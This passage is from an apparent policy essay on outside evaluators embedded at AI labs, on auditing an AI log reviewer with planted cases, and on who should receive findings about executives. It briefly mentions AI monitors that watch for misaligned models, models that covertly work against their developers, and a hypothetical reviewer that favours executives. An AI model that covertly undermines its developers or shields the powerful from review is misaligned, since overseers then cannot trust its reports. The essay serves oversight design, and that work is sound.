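On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, with "scoped rules of access", according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

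Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes in unusual detail the terms of a six-week pilot that started in early December. OpenAI approves the staff who take part. They can examine a handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts, and can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

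OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact non-public information, and Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The second restriction would be a serious problem for log review. Tarn's reviewer is its newest internal model, so under this rule an evaluator who found that the reviewer favoured executives couldn't tell the public.

Goodfire's arrangement looks least like an audit. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish some of what it learns. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

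Critics say the agreements fall far short of the employee-like access Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can see OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Apollo's staff can talk freely only to employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks OpenAI appears to be retreating from the September pledge.

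OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also says the agreements meet its commitments under the White House Accord, and Mowshowitz finds this claim plausible.

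The critics seem right about the pledge, because Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It is less clear how much this difference matters for studying models. METR, for example, can set its own priorities within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and it may not need Slack access for that. The difference would matter a great deal in an investigation of executives, who could influence where the evaluators were allowed to look.

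The rule on conversations would be the biggest obstacle. Apollo can't publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Suppose the same rule applied at Tarn, and an analyst there told an evaluator that the chief executive had ordered an exemption. Without other evidence, the evaluator would have to ask Tarn to confirm this before publishing it, and the request alone could reveal that someone had talked.

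According to Reuters, the labs have also discussed having their own employees observe evaluators at work, to stop trade secrets from leaking to rivals. That worry is reasonable, since evaluators may later work at another lab. But an observer who reports to the chief executive would make it almost impossible to investigate the chief executive confidentially. If a lab insists on observers for such an investigation, the board should choose them.

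### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. It said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). All three dispute OpenAI's explanation.

Two of the cases involve outside evaluators. Korbak was the technical contact for the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. Balesni said OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which implied that he had leaked intellectual property. He denies sharing any.

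Wang, by contrast, wrote that OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). She said she had once needed the access for her job and couldn't get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

OpenAI told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It denies dismissing people for raising concerns and says it remains committed to bringing in outside evaluators. METR declined to comment.

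OpenAI hasn't published evidence that would let outsiders judge who is right. But whoever is right, the dismissals may make its staff more cautious with evaluators, and the three researchers warned of a chilling effect on their former colleagues. Before evaluators arrive, a lab should write down what staff may tell them, and someone outside management should settle disputes about whether an employee exceeded those limits. Anyone who examines executives' records also needs written authority from the board, because an executive could otherwise treat the examination itself as misconduct.

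Usage logs add to the risk for staff who contact evaluators. If a Tarn analyst had a model help draft a note to an evaluator, the head of security could find the note in the analyst's log. Evaluators should therefore offer staff a way to reach them that doesn't pass through the lab's systems.

### Models but not people

| Lab | Evaluator | Announced subject |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risk assessments, including how much AI speeds up the lab's research |
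| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| OpenAI | METR | Misaligned behaviour in one large training run and, by preliminary agreement, the monitors |
| OpenAI | Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training |

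None of these subjects is the conduct of staff or executives. METR's proposed assessment of OpenAI's monitors comes closest to an audit of an AI reviewer, but those monitors watch for misaligned models. OpenAI could do very well in that assessment without anyone checking whether a model reads its executives' sessions.

There are two partial exceptions. Amodei's pledge covers whether Anthropic keeps to its safety practices and commitments, which depends on what its people do. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI similarly wants assessors to examine whether the team followed the conditions of a safety case, a structured argument that the company manages a particular risk adequately. An evaluator with either remit might well discover that an executive had ordered staff to skip a test, but would be much less likely to discover that the same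 executive had used an agent to plan the removal of the board.

Evaluators could examine the review of people only if their agreement named it as a subject, included executives, and barred management from narrowing the scope partway through. At Tarn, they would need the full history of the reviewer's settings, the exemption list, coverage figures for senior accounts and every closed alert about an executive. They would also need to interview security analysts in private. Access to all of Tarn's logs would matter less, because most failures of the review would show up in these records or in tests.

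Outside evaluators would also need some different skills. A mixed team might work best, because METR and Apollo know how models misbehave, while a fraud examiner knows how a finance director hides a payment and an employment lawyer knows what counts as evidence of misconduct.

### Planted cases that outsiders own

Evaluators can use planted cases to test the whole review. If the lab writes the cases, it can choose easy ones, and the people who run the reviewer may recognise them. Evaluators should therefore write the cases, choose when to insert them and keep the answers.

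Suppose the evaluator at Tarn writes a session in which the chief executive's account tells an agent to delete the results of a failed safety test. The evaluator first sends a hash of the case to the outside witnesses so that it can later prove the session was a test. An engineer outside the security team then runs the session through the gateway like any other, except that the agent's commands don't affect real files. The evaluator counts the case as caught only if an alert reaches someone able to act on it within, say, two days. The case tests the logs, the model, its instructions, the threshold and the analysts together, so if no alert arrives, the evaluator has to check each one separately to find the fault.

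The number of cases determines how much a clean result proves. If the reviewer misses a share *m* of such cases, and its misses are independent, the chance that it misses none of *n* is (1 − *m*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *m* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

After 60 cases without a miss, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is no higher than about 3/60, or 5%. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

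| Cases planted | Upper bound if none missed | Upper bound if one missed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 22% |
| 60 | 5% | 8% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.6% |

A reviewer might favour only one executive. If the evaluator spreads 60 cases evenly over five executives, each gets 12. If the reviewer catches all 12 for one executive, the upper bound on its miss rate for that person is still 22%. Twelve cases are enough to detect a strong bias, though, because a reviewer that missed 70% of one executive's cases would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of catching all 12.

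The bound also applies only to the kinds of cases the evaluator planted. In November 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found that measured miss rates ranged from 0.2% to 23%, depending on how researchers made the test cases. A lab that can choose the method could therefore largely determine its own score. The evaluator should make cases in several ways and publish a separate result for each.

Planting many cases can also change how analysts behave. Tarn's five executives run 100 sessions a day, so at the average rate they would trigger about 180 real alerts a year. If the evaluator added 60 planted cases and the reviewer caught them all, a quarter of the alerts about executives would be tests. Analysts might start to assume that any shocking alert was a test. They should have to treat each alert as real until the evaluator says otherwise.

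If the evaluator invents a log that appears to show a chief executive destroying evidence, and the log leaks, it could also ruin the executive's career. A lawyer outside the company could hold a sealed list of the planted cases and check it before anyone confronts an executive or calls the police. After publishing its results, the evaluator should retire the cases, because insiders could use them to train or adjust the reviewer for the next test.

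### Who should hear about an executive

An evaluator who finds that an executive has tampered with the review needs to report it to someone the executive can't fire or give orders to. The lab's own alerts about executives need the same kind of recipient, but an evaluator may also need to report the people who handle those alerts.

The most obvious recipient of an outside evaluator's findings is a committee of the board. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce is fairly good in this respect. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and can take disputes about access or redactions straight to the committee. Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, left the committee in 2024, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest.

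But the committee's members may not be independent of the company. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of OpenAI, points out that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the for-profit company's board. Directors with both roles could probably deal with an executive who had abused a model for personal gain, but it would be much harder for them to act on a finding that might wreck a planned stock market listing.

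Anthropic could use its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of its board. That gives them independence and some power to act. But a large enough majority of Anthropic's shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and the trustees would depend on the evaluator for technical advice.

A regulator is the only one of these recipients that could force a lab to hand over documents. But it may have no legal power over some kinds of misconduct, such as a chief executive secretly exempting their own account from review. Regularly giving governments damaging information about the people who run AI labs is also dangerous, because an official could use it as leverage to get special access to a model.

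Every finding about an executive should probably go to the board committee and to one outside body at the same time. The regulator could receive those that suggest a crime or a reportable incident, and any that the committee hasn't answered within, say, 30 days. This would make it hard for anyone to bury a finding, and the government wouldn't receive all of them.

California already has a rule of this kind for whistleblowers. Its 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to give safety staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers, and to share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. A report that accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing doesn't have to be shared with that person. The law's protection against retaliation covers employees, so outside evaluators probably can't rely on it, and their contracts should provide something similar.

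### What the law requires

The law requires little outside review of models, and the main AI laws in the EU, California and New York don't seem to require any outside review of how labs monitor their executives.

The EU goes furthest. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents, but not to use outside evaluators. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) adds a commitment to use independent external evaluators, with exceptions such as when a developer has searched for qualified ones and found none. The code is voluntary, but signing it is a way to show compliance with the Act, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed.

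Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to evaluate these models itself or appoint independent experts to do it. A lab can't choose or dismiss those experts, so they resemble Amodei's bank supervisors more than anyone now working at Anthropic or OpenAI does. They would still be evaluating the model and the developer's compliance with the Act. They might look at log review if a lab had described it to the Commission as one of its safeguards against theft or sabotage by insiders.

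SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how far outside evaluators were involved. A lab could probably comply by reporting that it used none. The framework must also describe how the lab protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes by people inside the company, which would include an engineer altering the reviewer's weights.

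New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows the Californian law. As signed, neither law seems to require an independent audit. But New York's adds an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The department has long sent examiners into companies that didn't choose them, so it would be well suited to enforcing a stronger rule later.

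These laws do give outsiders something to check. If a lab states in its published framework that it reviews all insiders, but its chief executive is exempt, the statement is false. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about a developer's compliance with its own framework. But a lab can avoid this risk by publishing less, so a disclosure law could discourage it from promising to review its executives.

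### How much of the logs outsiders may read

Privacy law limits who may read staff logs, and the limits are strictest in Europe. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a lab needs a legal basis for monitoring its European staff. Consent rarely counts, because an employee can't easily refuse an employer. Most labs would have to show that the monitoring serves a legitimate interest and is no more intrusive than necessary. They must also tell staff about the monitoring. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of an employee's privacy after his employer read his private messages without properly warning him how far the monitoring went.

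The GDPR also complicates the work of independent evaluators. A company that handles personal data for another is normally a "processor", which may act only on the other company's instructions. An evaluator that took instructions from the lab about which executives' logs to read wouldn't be independent. If the evaluator chooses the logs itself, it probably becomes a "controller", with its own duty to justify reading them and to answer requests from the people concerned. The contract should settle which role the evaluator has before it reads any logs.

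The AI Act may also apply to the reviewer, because it classes AI that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour as high-risk. That classification brings duties such as human oversight and informing the workers, though the Commission proposed in 2025 to delay them. In Germany, if staff have elected a works council, it also has a say over technology that can monitor them.

American law is more permissive. An employer that has given clear notice can usually monitor what staff do on its systems. New York requires employers to give new hires written notice of electronic monitoring. California gives employees rights over their personal data, including the right to know what their employer collects. A California lab that passed logs to an evaluator would generally need a contract limiting what the evaluator could do with them.

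Executives' logs may also contain legal advice. Showing that advice to an outsider can waive legal privilege, so a lab has a legitimate reason to withhold some sessions. An independent lawyer should choose which ones, because the executive's own staff could withhold embarrassing sessions by claiming they contain legal advice.

Evaluators can avoid much of this by reading as few real logs as possible. Settings, exemption lists and coverage figures contain little personal information, and planted cases contain none about what anyone really did. When evaluators need real sessions, the lab can replace names with codes and reveal an identity only after a session looks serious. Codes won't hide a chief executive's identity for long, because few other people at a lab use a model for tasks like drafting a letter to the board. Executives could instead agree to outside review as a condition of the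 job. Their consent would mean more than a junior engineer's because they have more power to negotiate their contracts.
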